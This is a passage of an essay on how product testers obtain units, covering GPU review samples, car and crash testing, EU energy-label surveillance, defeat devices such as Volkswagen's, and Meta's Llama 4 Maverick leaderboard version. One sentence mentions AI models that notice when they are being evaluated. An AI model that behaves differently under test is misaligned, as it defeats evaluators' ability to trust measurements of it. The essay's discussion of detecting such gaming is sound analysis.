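DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage*, found no such bias in film reviews. They tested whether publications owned by News Corp and Time Warner favoured films from their owners' studios. News Corp's critics gave films from 20th Century Fox higher ratings than films from other studios, but they may simply have liked that kind of film. When DellaVigna and Hermle used individual ratings from online platforms to match films that appealed to similar tastes, the difference disappeared. They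 could rule out a bias as small as one extra star, out of four, for every thirteen films.

They suggest that a critic's reputation may be worth more to the owner than a slightly better review of one film. This is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about the effect of free access. Critics usually see films early at screenings arranged by the studios, whether or not the studio and the critic's outlet have the same owner. If those invitations made critics kinder to every studio, a comparison between studios would not show it.

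None of these studies measures the effect of free review units. The nearest evidence may be a study by Dyck and Zingales, mentioned by Reuter and Zitzewitz, which found that media reports of company earnings tended to resemble the companies' own press releases. This would happen if reporters were trading favourable coverage for private information, which is a trade in access rather than money, but it could also have innocent explanations, such as reporters being in a hurry. To test the effect of free units directly, a researcher could give some reviewers a free product, have others buy the same one, and compare their verdicts. It is reasonable to believe that dependence on free units affects some reviews, but there is no good estimate of how much.

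### The manufacturer's side

Nvidia is not obliged to give anyone a graphics card, as Hollister and PC Gamer's reviewer both said while criticising the company. A manufacturer may have only a few dozen finished units before launch and hundreds of requests for them, so it has to refuse most. It can reasonably prefer reviewers who have a large audience, keep to embargoes and return what they borrow.

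However, a shortage of units can't explain what Nvidia did with the RTX 5060. Some reviewers already had the card and needed only the driver, which Nvidia could easily have sent to all of them.

Manufacturers also have fair complaints about testing. Stiftung Warentest got its smoke detector test wrong, and a lone reviewer working against a deadline probably makes more mistakes than a foundation with expert committees. Even Nvidia's complaint in 2020 had some merit. Lal and Franco agreed that ray tracing belonged in reviews, and a buyer who pays extra for it needs to know how well it works.

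Nvidia's response to its complaint put pressure on the reviewer. A manufacturer that objects to a review can write to the reviewer, publish its own measurements or ask for a correction, and readers can then judge who is right. If it withholds the next unit instead, the reviewer has a reason to give way even when the complaint is wrong. To avoid this, a manufacturer could announce a rule for allocating early units, such as by audience size or lottery, and keep to it after a bad review.

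### What disclosure can do

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, people who recommend a product should clearly disclose any tie to its seller that readers would not expect and that could affect how much they trust the recommendation. A free product counts as a tie even if the seller asked for nothing in return, and the 2023 version also mentions early access. The guides are not law, but they describe what the Commission is likely to treat as deceptive under consumer protection law.

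A YouTuber whose viewers might think he bought a card should therefore tell them if the manufacturer gave it to him. The Commission is less strict with reviewers employed by newspapers or television stations, because it thinks the audience probably understands that these reviewers did not buy the product.

When reviewers disclose a manufacturer's conditions, readers know to be careful but still lack the missing information. GameStar told its readers that Nvidia had chosen the games, settings and comparison cards. That was honest, and it is a large part of why the conditions are known. But readers still couldn't find out from the preview whether the RTX 5060 was much faster than the RTX 4060. Readers also can't adjust for a free card's influence on a verdict when they don't know how large that influence was.

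The rules also apply only to people who publish a recommendation. A reviewer the manufacturer has dropped has no free card to disclose, and readers on launch day may not notice that his review is missing. In the example of the ten reviewers, the average score would still be 8 even if all five who received the card fully disclosed it.

### When the tester buys the product

If a tester is willing to buy products, the manufacturer can withhold only early access. In 2018, Nvidia began to require a broad non-disclosure agreement from anyone who wanted information in advance. The editors of Heise and its sister magazine c't refused to sign it and accepted the loss of early access. They have since tested GeForce cards after launch, using cards they buy or get from Nvidia's partners. Borrowing from a partner avoids Nvidia's agreement, but the partner can still choose which card to send.

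Gamers Nexus bought two RTX 5060 cards, one in Taiwan and one from an online shop, and published its review on June 3, 15 days after the launch. Burke and Thang (2025) reported that the new card was usually about 20 percent faster than the RTX 4060. They could also judge it at the $330 and $360 they had paid rather than at Nvidia's price of $299, whereas a reviewer who gets a card before launch can only guess what shops will charge.

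Buying an RTX 5060 would not have let anyone test it before May 19, even if a shop had sold one early by mistake, because the card needed the new driver, which only Nvidia could supply. Nvidia could therefore set conditions until it released the driver to the public, just as an AI developer can when it offers early access to a model.

A reviewer who buys one company's products may still depend on other companies. Burke and Thang expected to buy all their Nvidia cards for some time, perhaps permanently. But in the same review they hinted that they were not yet allowed to show results for AMD's next card, the RX 9060 XT. Other manufacturers had also provided parts for the computer in which they tested the Nvidia card.

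## What anonymous purchase costs in time, money and depth

Gamers Nexus took 15 days after the RTX 5060 went on sale to publish its review of the card, and most buyers could have waited that long. A car costs over a hundred times as much and takes months to test, so a tester who insists on buying one gives up much more money and time.

### Waiting for a Toyota

Toyota redesigned the RAV4, the most popular vehicle in the United States that isn't a pickup truck, for the 2026 model year. Jacobs (2025) published *2026 Toyota RAV4 First Drive Review* on the website The Drive on October 22, 2025, by which time any embargo Toyota had set was over. J.D. Power's *2026 Toyota RAV4 Review* also came early, before exact prices were available.

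Consumer Reports rates only cars it has bought, so it had to wait until dealers had the 2026 Toyota RAV4. Consumer Reports' *2026 Toyota RAV4 Impresses With Powertrain, Infotainment, and Safety Advances* (2026) gave first impressions of the purchased car in May, about seven months after The Drive's review. The full results came later, after the usual 2,000 miles of breaking in and more than 50 tests. According to *Toyota RAV4 Road Test*, the testers also drive each car for thousands of miles on public roads over several months.

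The car was not yet on sale for some of those seven months, so buying it does not explain the whole delay. But breaking in a car takes several weeks, and even a tester who bought the first RAV4 to reach a showroom would publish a rating months after launch.

The people who buy during those months lose most from the delay, which doesn't harm anyone who can wait for the rating. Consumer Reports found that the new RAV4 was selling for about 4 percent more than the sticker price, or roughly $1,700 extra on a car like the one it bought. Early customers were paying that premium for a car that Consumer Reports had not yet rated.

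The share of buyers who must choose without a rating depends on how long the product stays on sale. If a car sells steadily for six years and the rating arrives after six months, one customer in 12 buys too early to use it. If a phone sells for only a year and the rating takes three months, the share is one in four, and probably more, because phones tend to sell best when they are new.

Readers who wait for testers to buy a car get a review of a version the testers chose. A manufacturer that lends the car can get a kinder review without tampering with it, by supplying a better-equipped version. The J.D. Power reviewer tried three versions that Toyota had supplied, the XSE, the Limited and the Woodland. Consumer Reports bought an XLE Premium, which costs less than any of them, and complained of hard plastics, thin armrests and a centre console that rubbed against the driver's right knee. It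 said buyers who wanted a plusher cabin would have to pay for the Limited. Edmunds, an American car-buying website, also bought an XLE Premium because it wanted a version from the heart of the market.

### What the products cost

Consumer Reports tests about 50 cars a year and reported spending more than $2 million on them in one year, or a little over $40,000 each. A RAV4 it bought cost $43,238, including $4,288 of options and a $1,450 delivery charge.

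Reselling the cars recovers part of the purchase price. If Consumer Reports got back 80 percent, the net cost would be about $8,600 for the RAV4 and about $400,000 for a year's cars. The share will vary by car, and RAV4 hybrids have usually held their value well. But the organisation has to pay the full price up front, and it can't sell a car until it has finished testing it.

Crash testers have almost nothing left to resell after a test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American group funded by insurers, rates cars using a side crash and three kinds of frontal crash. Putting one model through all four would use up four cars. Four of the cheapest all-wheel-drive RAV4s would cost $139,000.

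At these prices a tester can't buy enough cars to measure how much units of the same model vary. If they vary by 2 percent, comparing two models to within 1 percent takes about 31 of each. Thirty-one cars like Consumer Reports' RAV4 would cost $1.3 million, well over half of what it spends on cars in a year. Even one of each of the six all-wheel-drive hybrid versions it lists would cost about $240,000. Consumer Reports bought one RAV4 and borrowed a Woodland version from Toyota.

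Cost also determines which products get tested at all. In 2023 Stiftung Warentest published a test of six heat pumps, which its readers had long wanted. It describes the test as an expensive project with difficult logistics that became possible as a joint test with European partners. In the same year the foundation checked the declared sugar and fat content of 110 breakfast cereals and similar products, because cereal is cheap and reading labels costs little.

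### What doesn't come in the box

A bought product comes with an owner's manual, but not with engineering drawings, the manufacturer's diagnostic software, a list of planned changes or an engineer who can explain an odd result. A shopper also can't buy a prototype to see whether a fault has always been there.

Some of this information makes a test better. IIHS sometimes extends a hybrid's crash rating to the plug-in version after studying the manufacturer's drawings and descriptions, which saves it from crash-testing several more cars to learn much the same thing. It doesn't do this for fully electric versions. Its whiplash test also uses information from manufacturers about how to set up each seat, according to IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information*. Without that information, a laboratory might set up a good seat incorrectly and get a bad result.

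The manufacturer can also explain a strange measurement, as AMD did in 2013 when it blamed uneven fan speeds for the slower retail Radeon cards. The explanation helped because Tom's Hardware had retail cards and could test it on them.

Euro NCAP is the European programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) allows a manufacturer whose car does unexpectedly badly to ask for a retest if the first test was no later than four months after the first customer deliveries. The manufacturer must find the cause, fix it in production, arrange to update cars already built and pay for the new test. A tester with no contact with the manufacturer could report the same fault but would probably take longer to find its cause.

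Testers can get much of this information without accepting the product from the manufacturer. WardsAuto reported that most of the car industry's visitors to Consumer Reports' test track were engineers, and that they could be quite talkative. A track engineer who had once worked for Nissan said these visitors generally knew whether a cost-cutter had caused a fault by overruling someone's proposal. Consumer Reports could have these conversations about cars it had bought from dealers. The manufacturer's help is indispensable mainly when a tester needs a prototype or a tool the company doesn't sell.

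A magazine can only ask manufacturers for such help, but Euro NCAP can require it. Manufacturers must tell Euro NCAP about every version of a model and supply technical details and, for some tests, predicted results. If a manufacturer fails to supply the data for a car that one of Euro NCAP's member organisations has paid to test, the car scores zero for the part of the assessment that requires the data.

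### Borrowing first and buying later

Consumer Reports deals with the delay by publishing early impressions of cars it hasn't bought. It says in *2026 Toyota RAV4 PHEV Is Quick, Efficient, and Packed with Useful Tech* that Toyota lent it a plug-in RAV4 for early access. It lists the specifications under the heading "What we borrowed" and promises to buy its own car anonymously once dealers have the model. The later article on the XLE Premium has the heading "What we bought".

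Consumer Reports' ratings table, *Compact SUVs Ratings*, which Subaru's Canadian website reprinted, makes the same distinction. The new RAV4 was marked "CR's Take" and had no road-test score, while a Mitsubishi that was partway through the process was labeled "In Test".

Torque News reported that the organisation used to insist on paying rent for such cars. The RAV4 articles mention only borrowing and lending. Paying rent would reduce any sense of obligation, but Toyota would still choose the car.

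Consumer Reports put a borrowed Woodland through its accident-avoidance test to compare it with the XLE Premium it had bought. This was a sensible way to learn about a version that would have cost over $41,000 to buy, and Consumer Reports disclosed the loan in its road test. Still, if the borrowed car swerves better, part of the difference could come from fresh tyres or careful preparation.

Early impressions are most reliable for features that every unit shares, such as an intrusive console or a confusing menu. Braking distance and fuel economy depend more on the condition of the particular car, so testers should wait to measure those on the car they buy.

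### How crash testers get their cars

For crash tests at its own facility, IIHS buys cars from dealers like any other customer. IIHS's *About our tests* adds that a manufacturer that asks for a test outside the regular schedule has to reimburse the institute, so the manufacturer pays for the car but doesn't supply it.

But IIHS also rates some cars that it has not crashed itself. To get a new design rated sooner, a manufacturer can run certain tests and submit the videos, photographs and crash-dummy measurements. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) required the car to be "production-representative" and gave more freedom to companies with a track record. A company new to IIHS could submit only one crash test, the passenger-side small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier. The car first had to earn a good rating in IIHS's own driver-side version. IIHS revised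 these rules in August 2025.

It is surprising that IIHS was lenient about the passenger-side crash test, which it had introduced because manufacturers had strengthened the driver's side without always strengthening the other. The video and sensor data make a bad result hard to hide, but they can't show that the manufacturer crashed an ordinary car. IIHS also destroyed the detailed data once it had settled the rating, so nobody could recheck them if doubts arose later.

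Euro NCAP can buy cars anonymously from dealers, collect them from factories or choose them at random from production, according to its *Car safety testing*. It says in its protocol that test cars should ideally come from a dealer, a distribution centre or the production line, but that this often conflicts with the timetables of manufacturers, who want a rating on or soon after the day the car goes on sale.

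For a car that isn't on sale yet, Euro NCAP may send someone to the factory to pick cars at random. Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* also describes choosing at random from a list of vehicle identification numbers (VINs) that the manufacturer provides. The protocol calls one procedure the "20 VIN method", presumably because the list has 20 numbers. A manufacturer that wanted to cheat would then have to prepare 20 cars instead of one or two, which would be more expensive and harder to keep secret, but a large company could do it.

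The laboratory checks the cars when they arrive, including whether they have the latest software. If it finds prototype parts, or labels such as "sample", Euro NCAP repeats the test at the manufacturer's expense and withholds the rating until it has the new result. The manufacturer also can't use the 20 VIN method for its next two models. Euro NCAP instead selects those cars another way, such as from dealers' stock, at least a month after the first customers get theirs. These penalties are serious for a company planning a launch, but a manufacturer that cheated carefully would remove the labels before the check.

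Under an earlier edition, Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting (VSSTR) Protocol* (2019), the organisation considered the need for a second test high if it found suspicious parts in a car from a manufacturer's list, but low if it had bought the car anonymously from a dealer. The original result stood if the car behaved the same way in the second test and the relevant scores were at least 85 percent of the original ones. Some allowance is necessary because no two crashes are identical, but a manufacturer could have gained several percent without losing its rating.

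Accepting cars from the manufacturer doesn't guarantee a quick result either. The 2019 rules required a manufacturer that had put forward a new car to have the rating published within three months of the first deliveries, and the current rules allow six months.

### Products that nobody can buy anonymously

Testers can sometimes buy made-to-order products anonymously. Stiftung Warentest's testers, for example, got made-to-order spectacles by posing as customers. The same approach could work for a hearing aid or a fitted wardrobe if the tester has a plausible reason to want one. It fails for a lift or a ferry, because the seller will want to see the building or meet the crew.

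Products sold by contract are harder to buy anonymously, because a company that sells trains or hospital scanners knows all its customers and has a good idea what each will do with the product. The contract may also ban publishing test results. The tester's best option is usually to find a customer who already has the product and will allow measurements. The tester should choose that customer, because the manufacturer would probably suggest a satisfied one.

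Before a product goes on sale, testers can get it only from the manufacturer. The best substitute for buying from a shop is to choose units at random at the factory. Testers can also buy the product later to check whether the early units were typical.

### When to buy and when to borrow

A workable rule is that testers should buy the product whenever readers will take the result as a measurement of what they will get. Testers should accept a supplied unit only to learn something that a bought one can't show, or can't show in time. They should then choose the unit themselves if possible, and the report should say who supplied it. Once the product is on sale, they should buy one and repeat the most important measurements before giving a final rating.

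Suppose a manufacturer offers to lend a tester a phone ten days before it goes on sale. Readers will expect their own phones' batteries to last as long as the tested one, so the rule requires the tester to buy a phone. That costs perhaps $1,000 and delays the battery result by a week or two. In the meantime, she can use the borrowed phone to describe its size, buttons and menu layout. She can also run the battery test on it, to compare the result with the bought phone's.

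No tester will buy a hospital scanner that costs over a million dollars, though the manufacturer would happily demonstrate the one in its showroom. Under the rule, the tester should instead measure scanners already working in two or three hospitals she chooses. The manufacturer's technicians probably service those machines and might hear about the test in advance, so she would have to ask when they last came and what they changed. The result would be weaker than one from an anonymous purchase, but much more useful to the next hospital than a showroom demonstration.

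## How EU authorities buy and test products with energy labels

A magazine that wants to test a fridge the manufacturer has not specially prepared has to buy one and hope that nobody recognises the buyer. A market surveillance authority in the EU can also order the fridge under a false name, take it apart and make the manufacturer hand over the fridge's software. Consumer organisations do not have these powers, but the authorities can afford to test only a small share of the products on sale.

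### Manufacturers declare and authorities check

The EU energy label grades a product from A, the most efficient, to G. It covers 15 product groups, including fridges, washing machines, lamps and televisions. In a 2024 survey, 75 percent of people said the label directly influenced which home appliances they bought, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026).

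The manufacturer works out the grade itself, by testing the product or calculating the results from a similar model. It then declares values such as a fridge's volume and annual electricity use. Before selling the model in the EU, the manufacturer or its importer must register it in EPREL, the European Product Registry for Energy Labelling, which lists about two million models. Anyone can look up a model's label there, usually by scanning a QR code, but only the authorities can see the supporting documents.

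Most products don't need an independent test before they go on sale, though boilers do. The manufacturer also chooses which unit to test, so the declared values may come from a better unit than most. If the values are wrong, the label stays wrong until an authority checks it. Each country is responsible for checks on its own territory, though countries often run joint campaigns with EU funding.

### How authorities get hold of products

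*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* of the European Parliament and Council lists the powers that every EU country must give its authorities. Under Article 14, they can acquire samples "including under a cover identity", inspect them and reverse-engineer them. They can enter business premises and inspect products there without warning. They can demand technical documents and, where a check requires it, access to the software inside the product. A country may require its authorities to get court approval before using some of these powers.

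A cover identity is most useful for online orders, which would otherwise reveal the buyer. The European Service Network's *Tests of fridges show positive results* (2026) describes a recent joint campaign in which authorities in Croatia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania bought 18 fridges, 12 of them online.

National law determines whether authorities pay for the products they test, according to the EU Product Compliance Network's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a guide for inspectors. Where they don't pay, the inspector leaves an official sampling document and the product remains the company's property. Inspectors can take samples from shops and wholesalers, or from the manufacturer or importer, which also has the documents they need. They usually arrive unannounced and choose the units themselves. The guide recommends this as protection against unrepresentative samples,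 and it makes a fridge from a warehouse almost as good a sample as one from a shop.

In joint campaigns, authorities have often bought the products they test. Besides the fridges, they bought 74 barbecues, camping stoves and gas cookers in 13 countries to test them against the rules on gas appliances, paying €170 each on average, according to DIY International's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU tests* (2026). That comes to about €12,600 in total. A country may let its authority reclaim the full cost of a case, including the laboratory's bill, from a company whose product breaks the rules, but the public pays if the product passes.

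Large or made-to-order products are harder to obtain. EEPLIANT4's *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the newsletter of a joint European testing project, names getting access to them and avoiding "golden samples" among the authorities' continuing problems. EPREL lists more than 350,000 models of supermarket cabinet, for example, and many are customised for the buyer, so an inspector can't buy those off the shelf. The Product Compliance Network's guide suggests inspecting large products where a customer has installed them, which at least means the manufacturer didn't build the unit for the inspector.

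### One unit, then three more

The EU's 2019 label rules for fridges, available on EUR-Lex, set out a procedure that the EU also uses for many other products. The authority first checks that the label is no more favourable than the declared values, and that the declared values are no more favourable than the manufacturer's own test reports. If the label or the declared values are too favourable, the model fails at once, regardless of what a laboratory might measure.

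A laboratory then tests one unit. The results may differ from the declared values by up to a set margin, called the verification tolerance. A fridge may use up to 10 percent more electricity than declared, and its volume may be up to 3 percent or one litre smaller, whichever is greater. If the unit is within the tolerances, the model passes. Otherwise the authority tests three more units and averages only their results.

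Suppose three manufacturers each declare that their fridge uses 200 kWh a year. With the 10 percent tolerance, the limit is 220 kWh.

| Fridge | First unit | Next three units | Average of the three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 212 kWh | not needed | – | Pass |
| B | 226 kWh | 214, 219 and 223 kWh | 218.7 kWh | Pass |
| C | 226 kWh | 218, 224 and 227 kWh | 223 kWh | Fail |

Fridge B passes although two of its four units used more than 220 kWh. When a model fails, all equivalent models (the same appliance registered under other names or numbers) fail too. Authorities in other EU countries must presume that the failed model breaks the rules unless one of them has investigated and found otherwise.

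The tolerance protects honest manufacturers. Measurements vary slightly between laboratories and between units of the same model. If a manufacturer declared its fridges' true average and the authorities allowed no margin, about half of the fridges would fail.

The rules forbid manufacturers to use the 10 percent tolerance when they decide what to declare. Suppose a fridge uses 200 kWh. A manufacturer that could count on the tolerance would declare 182 kWh, because 10 percent more than 182 is just over 200. The label would understate the electricity use by 9 percent and might show a better grade. Competitors would have to do the same or look worse, and soon no label would give the true figure.

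The document check is meant to prevent this. If the manufacturer's own report gives 200 kWh, declaring 182 breaks the rules, even though the fridge would pass a laboratory test that measured 200. To pass the document check, the manufacturer would need a report that also showed 182.

The laboratory procedure is lenient. If a model uses, on average, exactly 10 percent more electricity than declared, its first unit has an even chance of passing. If that unit fails, the next three, taken together, also have an even chance, so the model passes about three times in four. A pass therefore means only that the authority did not find the product clearly worse than declared.

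In the campaign on fridges, three of the 18 models failed at first. Two passed after further checks, and the authorities could not reach a verdict on the third. The European Service Network, which publicised the results, notes that declared values often lie at the edge of a grade. A fridge labelled E may therefore measure as an F and still be within the tolerance.

The size of the tolerance depends on what the laboratory measures. For external power supplies, such as laptop chargers, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1782* (2019) allows 5 percent on efficiency. The heating and cooling capacity of air conditioners is among the values with no set tolerance, so the authorities had to choose one when they tested it in the project described next.

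### What the tests have found

EEPLIANT3, which ran from June 2019 to March 2024, was the largest joint campaign of its kind, with 24 authorities from 20 EU countries and Turkey. They looked for suspicious models, checked the documents and had accredited laboratories test some of the models that failed this check. The *EEPLIANT3 Publishable Report* (2024) by PROSAFE, which coordinated the project, gives the results of testing one unit of each model.

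| Product | Models tested | Failed the first test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners | 47 | 12 | 26% |
| Tumble dryers | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Local space heaters | 52 | 26 | 50% |
| Water heaters and storage tanks | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| Home ventilation units | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| Lamps and other light sources | 80 | 62 | 78% |
| All six groups | 265 | 143 | 54% |

The European Commission's report gives a lower figure for the same 265 products, with 43 percent failing on energy performance. The two figures probably differ because PROSAFE counted every kind of failed measurement. All 30 tumble dryers met the energy efficiency requirements, for example, but 12 failed on something else, such as how much moisture they left in the laundry.

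PROSAFE warns that these shares do not give a statistically valid picture of the market, because the inspectors deliberately looked for products likely to fail. Suppose 20 of 100 models on sale look suspicious and half of those would fail, while only 5 percent of the other 80 would. An authority that tests only the suspicious models will report a failure rate of 50 percent, but the rate for the whole market is 14 percent. Testing this way is a sensible way to find bad products with little money, but shoppers can't use the resulting failure rate to judge how likely a label is to be wrong.

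The failures in the table are also provisional. Authorities retested only 20 of the models, using three more units of each, and confirmed 13 of the failures. Five of the seven cleared models were air conditioners, whose results PROSAFE calls "puzzling". For the other products, the second round confirmed 12 of 14 failures. A single failed unit was therefore fairly good evidence against a model for most kinds of product, but not for air conditioners.

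The second round is less anonymous than the first. Under the project's method, authorities could obtain the three extra units after the manufacturer had disputed the first result, so the manufacturer already knew which model they would be looking for. PROSAFE doesn't suggest that any manufacturer took advantage of this, but one could send better units to the shops. An authority could prevent this by buying all four units at the start, though it usually wouldn't need three of them. In some countries, inspectors already set aside a sealed extra unit in case the company demands an independent test.

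Companies that broke the rules paid small fines. The 13 fines for air conditioners totalled €46,600, and the largest was €8,000. The Commission estimates that a laboratory test costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model, so a fine was often no larger than the cost of the test that found the fault. Losing the right to sell a model is probably a stronger deterrent. The authorities withdrew 13 air conditioners and 40 light sources from the market.

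Newer results for air conditioners look better. National authorities picked 14 models online and in shops in five countries, and a laboratory in Italy tested how well they cooled. All 14 met the efficiency requirements, according to the European Commission's *Air conditioner tests show good results, and some concerns* (2025). Three had information sheets that were incomplete or did not match their performance, and one of those was also missing from EPREL. These results don't show that the industry has improved since EEPLIANT3, because the authorities again chose models they considered risky and tested only 14. Even if one in ten such models broke the efficiency rules, a sample of 14 would contain none of them almost a quarter of the time.

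EEPLIANT4 began in May 2024 and will run until April 2029. It plans to test more than 300 products, including about 100 cooking appliances, 35 vacuum cleaners and 30 models of tyre for vans and lorries. In December 2025 most of the laboratory work had not yet been done, but inspectors had already found suppliers of internet-connected devices who did not publish the required information. In earlier campaigns, most faults in fridges were unrelated to electricity use, such as a volume smaller than declared. Overstating the volume can improve a fridge's energy grade, because the rules allow larger fridges to use more electricity.

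The project has also developed a partly random method for choosing products and asked the Commission to try it in pilot projects. Random selection would finally give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. But authorities would also spend more of their money testing products that pass, so it makes sense to choose only some of the products randomly.

### How much checking there is

The Commission's report of June 2026 describes enforcement as insufficient. In 2024, authorities in some countries inspected between 10 and 100 products under the energy label rules, while those in Ireland inspected 24,000 and those in Germany 73,000. In most of these inspections, authorities only looked at labels and documents in shops and online. Between 2017 and the end of 2025, countries recorded 3,147 in-depth inspections in the EU's shared database, and 57 percent of them found a breach. That is about one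 in-depth inspection for every 600 models in EPREL, although many of those models are minor variants of each other.

In mid-2025 the Commission began legal proceedings against Portugal and Romania because neither had reported any in-depth checks for 2023. The power to buy products under a cover identity does little to deter a manufacturer that sells mainly in a country that reports no such checks.

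The most common problems are with labels and documents. In EEPLIANT3, 82 percent of products in physical shops and 97 percent in online shops had a fault in their label display or documents. Many of these faults were minor, and a product with a missing document may still perform as declared. But missing documents make laboratory tests harder to use. Many of the lamps had no declared values, so the authorities had to compare their measurements with whatever the supplier had published.

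Alongside the report, the European Commission put forward its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which is meant to simplify the label rules. Manufacturers would no longer have to put a printed label in every box, and the Commission expects savings of up to €125 million a year in administrative costs. A representative of a manufacturer outside the EU would have to cooperate with the authorities and upload its signed mandate to EPREL, so that inspectors would know whom to hold responsible. Online shops would have to show the grade on more of their pages. Both the Parliament and the Council must approve the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Energy and tyre labelling*.

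These changes would make it easier to check documents and find the responsible company, but they would not pay for more laboratory tests. Authorities need those tests because even a complete EPREL entry can't reveal that a fridge uses 15 percent more electricity than declared.

### Products that recognise a test

Even buying under a cover identity doesn't help when every unit of a product can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars could. Their software used signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position to detect when the car was on a laboratory's test rollers, where the wheels turn without anyone steering.

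The cars passed their official laboratory tests, and no regulator was looking for such software. The discovery came from a study that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned from West Virginia University. The researchers rented or borrowed three diesel cars, fitted them with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads in 2013. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The same two cars met the limit when tested on rollers in a Californian laboratory.

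The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well. This showed that a diesel could pass on the road and that the equipment wasn't just giving high readings. But the study did not show why the Volkswagens failed. Volkswagen first offered technical explanations and updated the cars' software. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found too much pollution. In September 2015, after American regulators had refused to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted using software that cheated on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

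The scandal led the EU to fund ANTICSS, a project that looked for similar tricks in household appliances, as the Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* explains. The Oeko-Institut's *More than cheating software* reports that four laboratories tested 24 models and that six showed behaviour the project classed as circumvention or close to it. The researchers had chosen the models specially, so this does not mean that a quarter of all appliances behave this way.

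Some cases depended on the product's instructions rather than its software. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes instructions that produce a good result in the laboratory and, in theory, at home, but that customers would almost never follow. An oven manual might, for instance, tell users to take out all the racks before choosing the economy setting. The laboratory would do so, but a family baking a cake would leave a rack in. ANTICSS called such cases "borderline to circumvention".

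The project estimated that these practices could waste between 395 and 5,982 terajoules of energy a year, or roughly 0.1 to 1.7 terawatt-hours. The range is wide because nobody knows how many manufacturers use them. The upper figure comes from a scenario that the project considered theoretical.

By then, the EU had banned the most blatant form. The ban is in the 2019 rules for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines, lamps, televisions and other products, according to Kathrin Graulich, who coordinated ANTICSS. Under the fridge rules, a model fails if its maker designed it to detect a test and automatically change its performance to get a better result, even if its measurements are within the tolerances. All equivalent models fail too. But the ban covers only automatic changes, so it probably wouldn't apply to an oven manual with impractical instructions.

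The authorities also have to find the software. They can demand access to it or reverse-engineer it, but they need some reason to suspect a particular product, and a few lines of code are easy to miss. It is often simpler to change the test in a way that should not matter. The official fridge test measures electricity use at 16°C and 32°C. A fridge could be programmed to save electricity when the room stays at exactly either temperature and nobody opens the door for days. A laboratory could repeat the measurement at 20°C and 28°C, and open the door now and then. A fridge without such software would use about as much electricity as an engineer would predict, while one with it would use much more.

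The ANTICSS final report, written at the Oeko-Institut, calls for "modified" procedures of this kind. XDA Developers used the same idea when it disguised Geekbench to test the OnePlus 5, and it could also help with AI models that notice when they are being evaluated. However, a result from a modified test is not the official result. If a manufacturer disputes it, the authority has to show that the product was reacting to the official test and not just to the changed conditions.

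Sometimes the official test puts the product into a special state. To test a split air conditioner, which has one part indoors and another outside, the laboratory has to fix the compressor at speeds the manufacturer specifies. In a customer's home, the compressor runs without those settings, and PROSAFE reports considerable differences between the units' performance in the test and in real use. These differences can arise without cheating, and buying the air conditioner under a cover identity doesn't remove them, because the authority still has to test it with the manufacturer's settings. To find out what customers get, the authority would also have to measure the air conditioner while the unit controls its own compressor.

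## AI models that scored well but were not the ones released

Pontiac's engineers had to replace the engine with a bigger one to give Car and Driver a faster GTO in 1963. An AI developer can give a tester a different model by loading another file, and usually has many models to choose from.

### Why a model is easy to vary

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts during training. The developer saves copies of the weights along the way, and each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model. The developer may tune several versions from a late checkpoint, perhaps one that chats pleasantly and another that writes better code. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), developers typically finish with several candidates that are good at different things, so choosing the official one is often a compromise.

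The same weights can also produce different scores. A developer can let the model reason for longer before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and submit the most common answer. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that passes the model its task and gives it tools. The ranking website Arena has separate entries for Claude Opus 5 at high and at maximum effort, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

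Customers can't always tell from the name which version they are using. In August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the older GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month of release.

None of this is improper, provided that readers know which version earned a score.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement cited a score of 1417 on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their matchups. Maverick's score put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

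Testers soon discovered that the version of Maverick on Arena was not the one they could download, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports. Meta's announcement, which Willison's *Llama 4* reprints, had credited the score to "an experimental chat version", and the model's name on Arena ended in "Experimental". But Meta had not told readers that the downloadable version might score differently.

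Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so people could judge for themselves, and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

By April 12 the downloadable version ranked 32nd, 30 places below the unreleased version, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). But The Decoder pointed out that the scores of neighbouring models were often very close. The released model did respectably on an index that combines many benchmarks, ranking 15th of 101 when it came out, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

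Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was tuned for chat. The statement does not explain why Meta used that version's score to advertise a different one. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks.

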